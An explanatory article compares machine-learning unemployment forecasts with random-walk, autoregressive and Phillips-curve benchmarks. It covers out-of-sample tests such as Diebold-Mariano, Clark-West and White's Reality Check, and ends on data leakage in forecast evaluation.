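# Machine learning against Phillips-curve and autoregressive forecasts of unemployment

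## Unemployment forecasts and the methods compared

Unemployment forecasts predict the share of the labour force that will be out of work months or years from now. Central banks use them to set interest rates, and governments use them to plan budgets. For decades economists made these forecasts with small linear equations, either an autoregression (AR), which predicts a series from its own past values, or a Phillips curve, which ties unemployment to inflation. Machine learning uses a more flexible model and draws on a hundred or more economic series instead of a handful. Economists judge each new method by comparing its forecasts with a benchmark, the simple forecast that it has to beat. The benchmark for unemployment is unusually strong because of how the rate behaves.

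### How the unemployment rate behaves

The official US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, unemployed people have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. For October 2026, the Bureau's *Statistical summary table. Changes in selected labor force indicators* gives 7.068 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.683 million, a rate of 4.1%.

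People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 although employers cut 6,000 jobs. The labour force had shrunk by about 178,000.

Most of the time the unemployment rate barely moves. October's rate differed by 0.03 percentage points from the rate one month earlier, 0.05 from three months earlier, 0.20 from six months earlier and 0.18 from nine months earlier. It moves more in recessions. *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) dated the turning points of US unemployment from January 1948 to February 2020. The rate rose by an average of 1.9 points a year in contractions and fell by an average of 0.9 points a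 year in expansions. The rises and falls were about the same size, 3.7 points on average, so the rises were much shorter.

Dupraz and his co-authors also found that larger rises in unemployment were followed by larger falls. Each extra point of increase in a contraction was associated with an extra 1.12 points of decrease in the following expansion. The size of a fall had no reliable relation to the size of the next rise. Past unemployment therefore helps somewhat in predicting how far unemployment will fall in a recovery, but hardly at all in predicting how bad the next recession will be. These results come from ten US episodes, though. *The shape of business cycles* (2023) reports that in eight other countries, expansions reversed only about half of the preceding rise on average, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

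The unemployment rate is so persistent that "no change" is a good forecast. Nearly any model of its level can also have a high R-squared, the share of a series' variation that a model accounts for. A high R-squared is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose that each month the gap between the rate and its long-run mean is 0.99 times last month's gap, plus a random shock. One month ahead, a forecaster who knew this rule exactly would reach an R-squared of 0.98, and so would one who simply repeated last month's rate. The two figures differ only in the fourth decimal place. Knowing the rule would lower the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared miss) by 0.25% compared with the no-change forecast. Twelve months ahead the gain would be about 3%, so in this simple example longer horizons leave more room for skill.

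### Forecasts from the rate's own past

Write uₜ for the unemployment rate in month t and h for the horizon, the number of months ahead. The random-walk forecast is

ûₜ₊ₕ = uₜ

It has nothing to estimate. An AR in levels with p past values is

uₜ₊₁ = c + φ₁uₜ + φ₂uₜ₋₁ + … + φₚuₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁

where least squares supplies the constant c and the φ coefficients, and e is the part that the equation misses. AR(1) keeps only the first past value. When φ₁ is a little below 1, its forecasts drift slowly back towards the long-run mean. An AR in changes works instead with Δuₜ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁:

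Δuₜ₊₁ = c + ρ₁Δuₜ + … + ρₚΔuₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁

The forecaster adds the predicted change to the latest rate. This version doesn't pull the rate back toward a mean, and when the ρ coefficients are positive, a rate that has been rising is forecast to keep rising for a while. Setting c and every ρ to zero gives the random-walk forecast, so the random walk is nested in this model as a special case.

There are two ways to look further than one month ahead. An iterated forecast estimates the one-month equation, then feeds each prediction back in as if it were data until it reaches month h. A direct forecast estimates a separate regression for each horizon, for example

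uₜ₊ₕ − uₜ = cₕ + βₕΔuₜ + eₜ₊ₕ

and goes to month h in one step.

This example starts from the November 2026 rate of 4.0% and its last change of −0.1 percentage point. The AR(1) in changes has c = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.3. The AR(1) in levels has φ₁ = 0.99 and a long-run mean of 5.7%, the average in the calibrated model of Dupraz and colleagues. The coefficients are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

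| Forecast (%) | December 2026 (h = 1) | February 2027 (h = 3) | November 2027 (h = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| AR(1) in levels, iterated | 4.02 | 4.05 | 4.19 |
| AR(1) in changes, iterated | 3.97 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

For December the AR in changes gives 4.0 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 3.97. All three December forecasts are 4.0 when rounded to one decimal place, as the headline rate is. The next two changes the AR predicts are −0.009 and −0.0027, which bring its three-month forecast to 3.96, and later changes are close to zero. If the one-month equation were true, a direct regression for h = 3 would have a slope of 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 0.417 and give the same three-month forecast. If the equation is wrong, the two forecasts can differ.

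In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were typically more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Even so, machine-learning studies mostly use direct forecasts. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019) call this standard practice in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, but they cite Marcellino, Stock and Watson as finding a slight advantage for direct forecasts, the reverse of what that paper reported. The practical case for direct forecasts is strong when there are many predictors, because iterating would require forecasting each one.

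### From many predictors to one forecast

Those predictors usually come from FRED-MD, a public file of monthly US economic series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced the file with 134 series starting in January 1959, including industrial production, employment, housing permits, orders, prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The count changes as agencies retire series and start new ones, and *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) reports 128 series in FRED-MD. Earlier researchers had relied on commercial databases whose licences forbade them to share the data, and two teams starting from the same raw numbers could end up with different datasets. FRED-MD largely solved these problems. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page also offers vintages back to August 1999, each containing the file as it stood in a given month, before later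 revisions.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues set out a template that nearly all the learning methods fit. The forecaster chooses a family of functions, then picks the one that minimises its errors on past data plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is a form of regularisation, a restriction that keeps a flexible model from fitting noise. The forecaster also has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by trying several values on data held back from the fit.

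Penalised regression keeps the linear equation and restrains its coefficients. Ridge regression minimises

Σ(yₜ₊ₕ − Zₜβ)² + λΣβₖ²

where y is the target, Z holds the predictors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares; as λ grows, every coefficient shrinks towards zero. The lasso penalises absolute values instead of squares, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those predictors, and the elastic net mixes both penalties. If the target is the change in unemployment, a heavy penalty leaves little except the average past change, and the forecast ends up close to the random walk.

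A factor model condenses the predictors into a few factors before it forecasts. Principal component analysis finds these factors, which are weighted averages of the series that account for most of their joint movement. A regression then predicts the target from the factors and the target's past values. In FRED-MD, McCracken and Ng found that eight factors account for 48% of the variation across all series. The first alone accounts for 16% and mostly tracks output and employment. To fill in a missing value, their routine starts with the series' mean, estimates the factors, replaces the mean with the value that the factors imply, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The unemployment rate itself has a gap at October 2025 because of the US government shutdown.

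Random forests replace the linear equation with regression trees. A regression tree splits past months into groups using thresholds, such as whether jobless claims rose by more than some amount, chosen to make outcomes within each group as similar as possible. Its forecast is the average outcome in the current month's group. A forest averages the forecasts of several hundred trees, each fitted to a random sample of months with a random subset of predictors available at each split, which makes the result more stable. Because every forecast is an average of past outcomes, a forest cannot predict a jump in unemployment larger than any in the data used to fit it.

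Kernel ridge regression forecasts by resemblance. A kernel function k scores how similar two months' predictors are; the common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical months and nearly 0 for very different ones. The forecast is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = Σᵢ αᵢ k(Zᵢ, Zₜ), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of past months, I is the identity matrix and λ is again the ridge penalty. The formula is what ridge regression would give on a very large set of curved and interacting transformations of the predictors, yet nobody has to write those transformations down. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues favour the method partly because it has an exact solution, which takes one inversion of a matrix with as many rows as there are months.

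A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the last layer adds up the results into a forecast. No formula gives the best weights, so an algorithm starts from random ones and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. Two runs on the same data can therefore give different forecasts. Even a network with 130 predictors and one layer of ten units has 1,321 weights.

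### Three sources of error

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues split the miss of any forecast into three parts:

yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ = [g*(Zₜ) − g(Zₜ)] + [g(Zₜ) − ĝ(Zₜ)] + eₜ₊ₕ

Here g* is the true relation between predictors and target, g is the form the forecaster chose, and ĝ is that form with coefficients estimated from the data. The first bracket is approximation error, which arises when the chosen form cannot match the true relation. The second is estimation error, which arises because limited data leave the coefficients imprecise, and the last term is unavoidable.

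Some of the unavoidable error comes from news that nobody had when the forecast was made, and some comes from survey noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that its monthly count of unemployed people is within about 300,000 of the true figure nine times out of ten. With a labour force of 171 million, even a forecaster who knew the true unemployment rate would typically miss the published one by about a tenth of a point. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) notes that monthly moves of 0.1 point, and often of 0.2, are within the range of sampling variation. The December forecasts in the table above are only 0.05 points apart, so one month's result can't show which of the three methods is more accurate, though an average over several hundred months might.

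Flexible methods are meant to reduce approximation error, which is a real problem for linear models of unemployment. Unemployment climbs about twice as fast as it declines, but a linear AR responds to a rise and a fall of the same size in the same way, with the sign reversed. A forest or a kernel method can represent the asymmetry by projecting a further sharp increase after a jump in jobless claims and a slow drift downwards in ordinary times.

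As a rule of thumb, estimating k coefficients by least squares from T observations raises the expected squared forecast error by a fraction k/T. McCracken and Ng's panel from March 1960 to December 2014 has 658 months, so estimating two coefficients adds about 0.15% to the RMSE. In the stylised case, the true AR(1) rule beat the random walk by a quarter of one per cent, and this estimation error would remove more than half of that gain. With 300 months it would add 0.33%, and the random walk would forecast better despite being the wrong model. A plain regression on 130 predictors would add about 9%, even without lags of those predictors. The neural network with 1,321 weights has two for every month of data, and without strong regularisation it could fit the past almost perfectly and forecast badly.

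Regularisation reduces estimation error but makes the approximation less accurate, and the best balance is hard to know in advance. Adding even one factor can make a forecast worse. When McCracken and Ng added a second factor to their equation for industrial production, the mean squared error of the 12-month forecast rose from 9.22 to 11.20. The choice between direct and iterated forecasts involves the same trade-off. Using theory and simulations, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann found in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* that iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main problem, as in short samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the equation has the wrong form.

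The number of months in the data also overstates the evidence. A flexible model might improve forecasts mostly by capturing how unemployment behaves around recessions, but only seven of the ten contractions that Dupraz and colleagues dated began after FRED-MD's first month, and the pandemic makes eight. With more than a hundred series, an algorithm can easily find some that moved before most of those episodes by chance. This is why Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, still value simple methods, which they describe as robust and less prone to overfitting. A tree that splits on house prices, for example, could isolate the rise in unemployment that ended in 2009 but be useless in early 2020.

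## How an out-of-sample test compares two forecasts

An out-of-sample test checks whether a new method would have beaten the benchmark in the past. The researcher picks a past month, fits both models to the data up to that point, records their forecasts, then moves forward one month and repeats the process. This produces two series of forecast errors, both from months after the data used in fitting. For unemployment the two series are usually very similar, so the researcher also needs a way to tell a real difference from one due to chance.

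### Replaying history

Before the test, the researcher fixes the target, the horizon and the loss, which is the penalty for a miss. Most studies use squared error. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) also lists absolute error and an asymmetric loss, which penalises misses in one direction more heavily. An asymmetric loss would suit a government that fears an unexpected rise in unemployment more than an unexpected fall. Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so including the pandemic in the test period can decide the result. The US rate jumped by more than ten percentage points in April 2020, and a ten-point miss in that month adds as much squared error as about 4,400 months of ordinary misses of 0.15 points.

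With a three-month horizon, a test might make its first forecast using data through December 1999. The latest complete example at that date pairs September's predictors with December's unemployment rate. The researcher fits both models on the examples up to that one, then uses December's predictors to forecast March 2000. A month later, the researcher adds one more example and repeats the steps to forecast April. After 300 rounds, the forecasts run to February 2025. A stricter test also uses each month's vintage, the data as published at the time, so that later revisions can't affect the forecasts. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) does this for FRED-MD with an AR(1) as the benchmark.

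An expanding window keeps every month since the start of the data, so the estimates grow more precise as the test proceeds. A rolling window keeps a fixed number of recent months, say 120, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Giacomini and White favour rolling windows because laws, technology and the agencies' ways of measuring the economy change, and a relation estimated on data from decades ago may no longer hold. But using fewer months increases estimation error. By the k/T rule of thumb, estimating two coefficients adds about 1.7% to the expected squared error with 120 months of data and 0.3% with 600.

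At the end the researcher averages each model's squared errors and computes

RMSE ratio = √(MSE₂ / MSE₁)

where MSE is the mean squared error, model 1 is the benchmark and model 2 is the challenger. If the benchmark's MSE is 0.0400 (a typical miss of 0.20 percentage points) and the challenger's is 0.0360, the ratio is 0.95. The challenger's errors are about 5% smaller.

### Choosing settings before the test

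Forecasters use held-out data to choose a model's settings, such as the ridge penalty λ. According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025), economists had long used held-out data to judge finished models, and machine-learning practitioners have extended its use to every stage of building them.

Researchers need separate data for choosing a model and testing it, because a model chosen for its accuracy in the test period may owe some of that accuracy to luck. A researcher might fit each candidate on a training period that ends in 1989, compare the candidates on a validation period covering the 1990s, and test only the best one on data from 2000 onwards. Suppose ten models are in the long run exactly as accurate as the benchmark, but chance moves each model's measured MSE relative to the benchmark's, with a standard error of 0.0017. If these chance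 movements are independent, the best of the ten will appear to lower the MSE by 0.0027 on average. With a benchmark MSE of 0.0400, that gives an RMSE ratio of 0.97.

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) presents a free forecasting application that separates model selection from testing. The software tunes and selects models by cross-validation within the training period, always scoring them on months that come after those used for fitting. It also uses the training period to choose the benchmark, taking the stronger of the random walk and the training mean. It uses the test period once, for the selected model. Because the selection made no use of the test months, comparing that model with the benchmark is a valid test of a single hypothesis. Gogas treats comparisons with the nine or so rejected models only as descriptions of how close the choice was.

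When the horizon is long, a single fit can use outcomes that were still unknown at the time of the first test forecast. With a horizon of 12 months, the last 11 training examples have targets dated after that forecast. Gogas removes the final h − 1 examples from the training period for this reason, though users of the application have to switch this on themselves. Refitting at every step only on examples whose targets are already known, as in the replay above, avoids the problem.

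### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test of whether an RMSE ratio reflects more than luck comes from Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, which appeared in a journal as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each month in the test period, take the difference between the two losses:

dₜ = (yₜ − ŷ₁ₜ)² − (yₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²

A positive value means that the challenger was closer. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. The statistic is the ordinary t-ratio for that hypothesis,

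DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of dₜ, adjusted for any correlation over time. With enough forecasts, DM follows a standard normal distribution when accuracy is equal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Working with monthly differences is important because both models miss the same surprises. Their errors are highly correlated, and a test that treated them as independent would be wrong. Diebold and Mariano also allowed for errors that are biased or far from normal, and for losses other than squared error.

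Suppose the average difference is 0.004, as in the example with an RMSE ratio of 0.95. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the test covers 300 months, the standard error is 0.03/√300 = 0.00173. Then DM = 0.004/0.00173 = 2.31, so the challenger's advantage is significant.

Smaller advantages are much harder to establish. If the challenger is the best possible forecast and the benchmark's MSE is larger by a fraction δ, the DM statistic for n one-month-ahead forecasts averages about √(nδ)/2. With 300 forecasts, this average reaches 1.96 only if δ is about 5%, or an RMSE ratio of about 0.975. For the AR(1) rule with a coefficient of 0.99, δ is only 0.5%, so even a forecaster who knew the rule exactly would need about 3,060 months, or 255 years, for the statistic to average 1.96. Finding that two unemployment forecasts are "not significantly different" is therefore weak evidence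 that they are equally good.

At longer horizons there is also less information in each month. A 12-month forecast made in January and another made in February share 11 months of the future, so a shock in that stretch hits both. For the random walk the h-month error is the sum of h monthly shocks:

uₜ₊ₕ − uₜ = eₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₂ + … + eₜ₊ₕ

If the shocks are independent, errors from forecasts made j months apart have h − j shocks in common and a correlation of 1 − j/h, which falls to zero once the forecasts no longer overlap. This happens even to the best possible forecast. When the gap between the two models' forecasts changes slowly, the loss differences have nearly the same correlations. The variance of their average is then larger by a factor of

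1 + 2 Σⱼ (1 − j/h) = h, summing over j from 1 to h − 1

The table applies this factor to the example, with the same average difference and standard deviation at each horizon.

| Horizon (months) | Variance multiplied by | DM statistic | Equivalent number of independent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.67 | 25 |

Tripling the variance is enough to turn a significant result into an insignificant one. Software differs in how it estimates the adjustment. Gogas gives full weight to correlations up to lag h − 1. Aptech, a maker of statistical software, documents a version with Newey-West weights, which count distant lags for less. In the 12-month case these weights would put the factor at about 8 instead of 12 and raise the statistic from 0.67 to 0.82. Both apply a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold for short test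 periods, which multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

For 12-month forecasts, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold small-sample correction multiplies the Diebold-Mariano statistic by 0.96 with 300 forecasts but by 0.81 with 60. Studies usually report several horizons, each with its own test, although the errors at different horizons overlap. *Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons* extends the Diebold-Mariano test to several horizons jointly.

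### When the challenger contains the benchmark

Most unemployment comparisons violate an assumption behind the normal distribution of DM because one model is nested in the other. The random walk is nested in an AR in changes, and an AR is nested in a regression that adds inflation or factors to the lags. Suppose the added predictors are useless, so their true coefficients are zero. If the researcher knew this, the two forecasts would be identical. But the researcher has to estimate the coefficients, and the estimates differ slightly from zero, which adds noise to the larger model's forecasts. The larger model will then tend to have a higher average loss, so an average loss difference of zero would suggest that its predictors contain useful information.

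Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, worked out how much to allow for this noise. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two models and let g = ŷ₂ − ŷ₁ be the gap between their forecasts. Then e₂ = e₁ − g, and

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁g − g²

Averaging over the test period gives

MSE₁ − MSE₂ = 2·mean(e₁g) − mean(g²)

If the extra predictors are useless, the gap is pure noise and has no relation to the benchmark's errors. The first term on the right then averages about zero and leaves −mean(g²), which is negative. Clark and West add this amount back:

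adjusted difference = MSE₁ − [MSE₂ − mean(g²)] = 2·mean(e₁g)

The researcher computes e₁² − e₂² + g² for each month and takes the t-ratio of the average, with the usual adjustment for overlap at horizons beyond one month. The test is one-sided because the only alternative of interest is that the larger model is better. The critical values are 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level.

Suppose the benchmark's MSE is 0.0400, the larger model's is 0.0405 and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 0.0020. The raw difference is −0.0005, and the larger model's RMSE is 1.006 times the benchmark's, so the benchmark forecast slightly better. The adjusted difference is 0.0400 − (0.0405 − 0.0020) = +0.0015. If the standard error of the adjusted difference is small enough, a researcher using the test will still conclude that the extra predictors help.

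Both results can be right, because mean(e₁g) = 0.00075 is positive. When the larger model forecast higher unemployment than the benchmark, unemployment did tend to come in above the benchmark forecast, only by less than the larger model predicted. Moving a fraction w of the way from the benchmark's forecast to the larger model's gives an MSE of

0.0400 − 2w(0.00075) + w²(0.0020)

which is lowest at w = 0.375, where it equals 0.0397. The predictors did contain information, and the fitted coefficients overreacted to it. A forecaster could not have known the best w in advance, but shrinking the coefficients with a penalty is an attempt to get the same benefit.

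Simulations in Clark and West show that the raw comparison works badly for nested models. In 48 sets of simulations with useless predictors, a correct test at the 10% level should find an improvement 10% of the time. The median rate was about 8% with the adjustment and below 1% without it, so the unadjusted test almost never favoured the larger model. In a note on Estima's *DMARIANO*, a routine that runs the Diebold-Mariano test, Todd Clark wrote that if the conventional test does reject the small model in favour of the large one at a short horizon, that is a good sign that the large model is more accurate.

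The adjustment is widely used, but Clark and West had no formal proof that the normal critical values are safe. They checked the values against 400 tabulated cases, using linear models fitted by least squares with up to 20 extra predictors. A random forest and a neural network with 130 inputs are both far outside those cases.

### Information and accuracy

The Clark-West test checks whether the extra predictors would improve the forecast if the forecaster knew their true coefficients. But a central bank choosing a forecast for next year has to use estimated coefficients, and Giacomini and White designed their test for this problem. They compare whole forecasting methods, meaning the model, its estimation procedure and its window of data. A correct model with many badly estimated coefficients can forecast less accurately than a simpler, wrong one, and their test can detect this.

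Their hypothesis is that, given everything known at time t, the expected losses of the two forecasts are equal:

E[dₜ₊₁ | information at t] = 0

The test treats the estimated coefficients as part of each forecast, so it counts estimation error against a model instead of adjusting for it. It requires the estimation window to stay the same length as the test period grows, which rules out the expanding windows that many forecasters prefer. With a fixed window, estimation error does not shrink to zero, so comparing nested models poses no special difficulty.

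To run the test, the researcher picks variables that might predict which method will do better next month, such as a recession indicator or the latest loss difference. When the only variable is a constant, the test is close to Diebold-Mariano. Otherwise, in the simplest version for one-month forecasts, the researcher regresses dₜ₊₁ on the chosen variables and compares n times the regression's uncentred R-squared with a chi-squared distribution. With two variables and 300 months, an R-squared of 0.03 gives a statistic of 9, above the 5% critical value of 5.99. A forecaster can then use the fitted regression to choose between methods, for example the random walk in ordinary months and a flexible model whenever the regression predicts that it will have the lower loss.

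Giacomini and White applied the test to three methods that use 146 monthly US series to forecast four price indexes and four measures of real activity 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. For the price indexes, none of the methods did detectably better than an autoregression. For real activity, Bayesian shrinkage performed best, while selecting predictors one after another often did worse than an autoregression or a random walk. The published version, Giacomini and White (2006), emphasises that neither model has to be correct for the framework to apply, which suits machine learning.

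With squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected loss only if the best possible forecast is exactly halfway between them. Giacomini and White used this fact to construct data for their simulations. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, used it to criticize the hypothesis of equal conditional expected accuracy. For that hypothesis to hold every month, the best possible forecast would always have to equal the average of the two forecasts, including their estimation errors, and there is no reason why it should. The simple version of the test also assumes that one-month loss differences are uncorrelated over time, and Zhu and Timmermann show that it can reject far too often when they are correlated. Their criticism doesn't affect the weaker hypothesis that two methods are equally accurate on average, which is the one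 most applied papers test and the one a forecaster should usually want to test.

### Comparing many models at once

A machine-learning study usually tests more than one model against the benchmark. If 20 useless models are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates the problem with a newsletter fraud. The fraudster tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct prediction. After five weeks, 32 of the original 1,024 people have received only correct forecasts.

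White's Reality Check tests the hypothesis that the best model is no better than the benchmark. The researcher computes each model's average gain over the benchmark and notes the largest. A bootstrap then estimates how large the largest gain would be by luck alone. It builds artificial test periods from randomly chosen blocks of months, which preserves the correlation over time, and uses the same months for every model. The researcher subtracts each model's actual average gain from its average gain in each artificial period, so that every model is equal to the benchmark on average, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this result exceeds the largest actual gain. The researcher doesn't have to refit the models, which saves a lot of computing time when they are neural networks.

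*Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (Hansen, 2003) points out that adding bad models can keep the test from detecting a good one. Tested alone, the challenger with an average gain of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.0017 has a one-sided p-value of 0.01. Suppose we add an erratic model that does much worse than the benchmark, with an average gain of −0.05 and a standard error of 0.02. The Reality Check treats this model as equal to the benchmark in the artificial periods, so its gain will exceed 0.004 by luck in 42% of them. This raises the p-value to at least 0.42, even though the challenger's forecasts haven't changed.

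Hansen attributed the problem to two features of the Reality Check. It does not scale gains by their standard errors, and it assumes the case least favourable to finding an improvement. His test of superior predictive ability divides each gain by its standard error and does not treat clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. In the example, the erratic model is 2.5 standard errors below the benchmark, so it would hardly affect the result.

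The Model Confidence Set, by Hansen, Lunde and Nason, does not need a benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher drops the worst model and tests again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form a set that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the data are uninformative, the set stays large. For unemployment, it would not be surprising if the set were large and still included the random walk.

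These methods correct only for the models the researcher includes. White notes that economists usually have a single history, and that correcting for other researchers' searches would require their forecasts too. Many studies have used the same US unemployment series. Anyone who designs a model today knows what happened in 2008 and 2020 and can hardly avoid choosing predictors with those years in mind. The theory behind the Reality Check and Hansen's test also assumes that the benchmark isn't nested in its challengers, but the random walk often is.

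### Advantages that come and go

An average gain doesn't show when a model did well, which matters a lot for how a forecaster would use it. An average gain of 0.004 over 300 months might come from a steady advantage, or from a gain of 0.024 in 50 months around recessions and none in the other 250.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) tracks how the relative accuracy of two forecasts changes over the test period. The researcher computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic on a moving window, for example 60 months at a time, and plots it against the date. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts were equally accurate throughout. The largest statistic from many overlapping windows will often exceed 1.96 by chance, so the test uses a higher critical value, which depends on how much of the test period each window covers. Unlike Giacomini and White's conditional test, the fluctuation test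 doesn't require the researcher to choose in advance a variable that might predict which forecast will be more accurate.

The plot is often more useful than the test result because it shows when the model had an advantage. If the line rises only in windows that include 2008 or 2020, the advantage comes from one or two episodes, however many months they contain. A test period from March 2000 to February 2025 includes only three US recessions.

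### The case for in-sample tests

An out-of-sample test uses the early months only to fit the models and compares their forecasts only over the test period. According to Giacomini and White, Inoue and Kilian argued in 2002 that this wastes data if the aim is to learn whether a predictor has any relation to the target. A conventional test of the predictor's coefficient uses the full sample, so it has more power, meaning a better chance of finding a relation that exists. Suppose a predictor's t-ratio averages 2.8 on 600 months of data. A test at the 5% level will then detect the relation about 80% of the time, but the same test on half of the data will detect it only about half the time. A predictor that passes in-sample and fails out-of-sample may therefore have a real relation to the target that the out-of-sample test was too weak to detect, though the usual interpretation is that the in-sample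 result was spurious.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, made the loss explicit. A Wald statistic is a conventional in-sample measure of the evidence that a set of coefficients differs from zero; for one coefficient it is the squared t-ratio. For nested regressions with an expanding window, they proved that the out-of-sample gain is, in large samples, the difference between two Wald statistics. In the simplest one-month case

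T ≈ W(full sample) − W(initial sample) + q·ln ρ

where T is the total reduction in squared error over the test period divided by the error variance, q is the number of added predictors and ρ is the share of the data in the initial sample. The approximation is close. With 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides was between 0.93 and 0.98 across their simulations.

Suppose there is one added predictor, the initial sample is half of the data, and the full-sample Wald statistic is 10, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. If the initial sample's statistic is 1, then T = 10 − 1 − 0.69 = 8.3, and the larger model forecasts much better. If it is 6, T is 3.3. If it is 10, T is −0.7 and the larger model forecasts worse, although the full-sample evidence is the same in all three cases. Someone who believes the relation is stable would say the subtraction discards good evidence. But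 a forecaster may find it useful, because when the later half of the data adds nothing, the relation may have disappeared, and a full-sample test would not reveal that.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold largely favored in-sample methods for comparing models. He had meant the Diebold-Mariano test for comparing forecasts, such as those from two surveys, whose underlying models may be unknown. Economists mostly used it to compare models by simulating forecasts over past data. Diebold considered full-sample procedures simpler and more convincing for that purpose, and he rejected as largely false the idea that simulated out-of-sample tests give the best protection against overfitting. He did think such tests were useful for learning how models performed in particular historical episodes.

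The replies defend out-of-sample tests on two grounds, data mining and instability. Granger, whom Giacomini and White quote, worried that a model presented to readers may be the product of many unreported attempts on the same data. Such a model can fit well and forecast badly. Zhu and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample tests can have substantially less power, but they add, citing work by Hansen and Timmermann, that these tests are less prone to the biases of data mining. The protection is only partial, because a researcher can also search for a model that does well in the test period. On instability, Giacomini and White see little reason to simulate forecasts if the aim is to estimate fixed coefficients in an unchanging economy. They believe the economy does change, so a record of past forecasts shows whether a method stayed accurate as it changed.

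Both sides mostly had regressions with few coefficients in mind. The full-sample alternatives depend on knowing how much a model's complexity inflates its in-sample fit. This is easy for a regression, because the researcher can count coefficients. There is no agreed equivalent count for a random forest, or for a neural network whose settings came from a search over hundreds of candidates. Economists who want to evaluate such methods on unemployment therefore have little choice but to hold data back and accept the resulting low statistical power.

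A researcher can run both in-sample and out-of-sample tests on a Phillips curve with two or three coefficients. If inflation has a significant coefficient in the full sample but doesn't improve forecasts out of sample, there are at least three possible explanations: the relation is real but so weak that the error from estimating it outweighs the gain in accuracy, it held only in some decades, or the test period was too short to detect it. The Clark-West statistic helps assess the first explanation and the fluctuation test helps assess the second, but the third can be resolved only with more data.

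## Data leakage and false reports of success

An out-of-sample test assumes that each forecast uses only information available at the time. Data leakage breaks this assumption, usually making a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 30 fields and 648 papers. It includes no review of economic forecasting, so it can't show how common leakage is there, but most of the errors on it are easy to make with unemployment data.

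### How future information gets into a test

A random split assigns months to the training and test data at random rather than by date. Suppose April 2020 falls in the test data while March and May stay in the training data. The unemployment rate was 4.4% in March, 14.8% in April and 13.2% in May, according to *Unemployment Rate (UNRATE)* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. A flexible model with slowly drifting predictors, such as the price level, can place April between its two neighbours and forecast something near their average, 8.8%. That misses by 6.0 points, while a random-walk forecast made in March misses by 10.4. If unemployment follows a random walk, averaging the months on either side halves the random-walk forecast's expected squared error, for an RMSE ratio of 0.71. A real forecaster cannot get this gain, because it requires knowing the rate in the month after the one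 being forecast.

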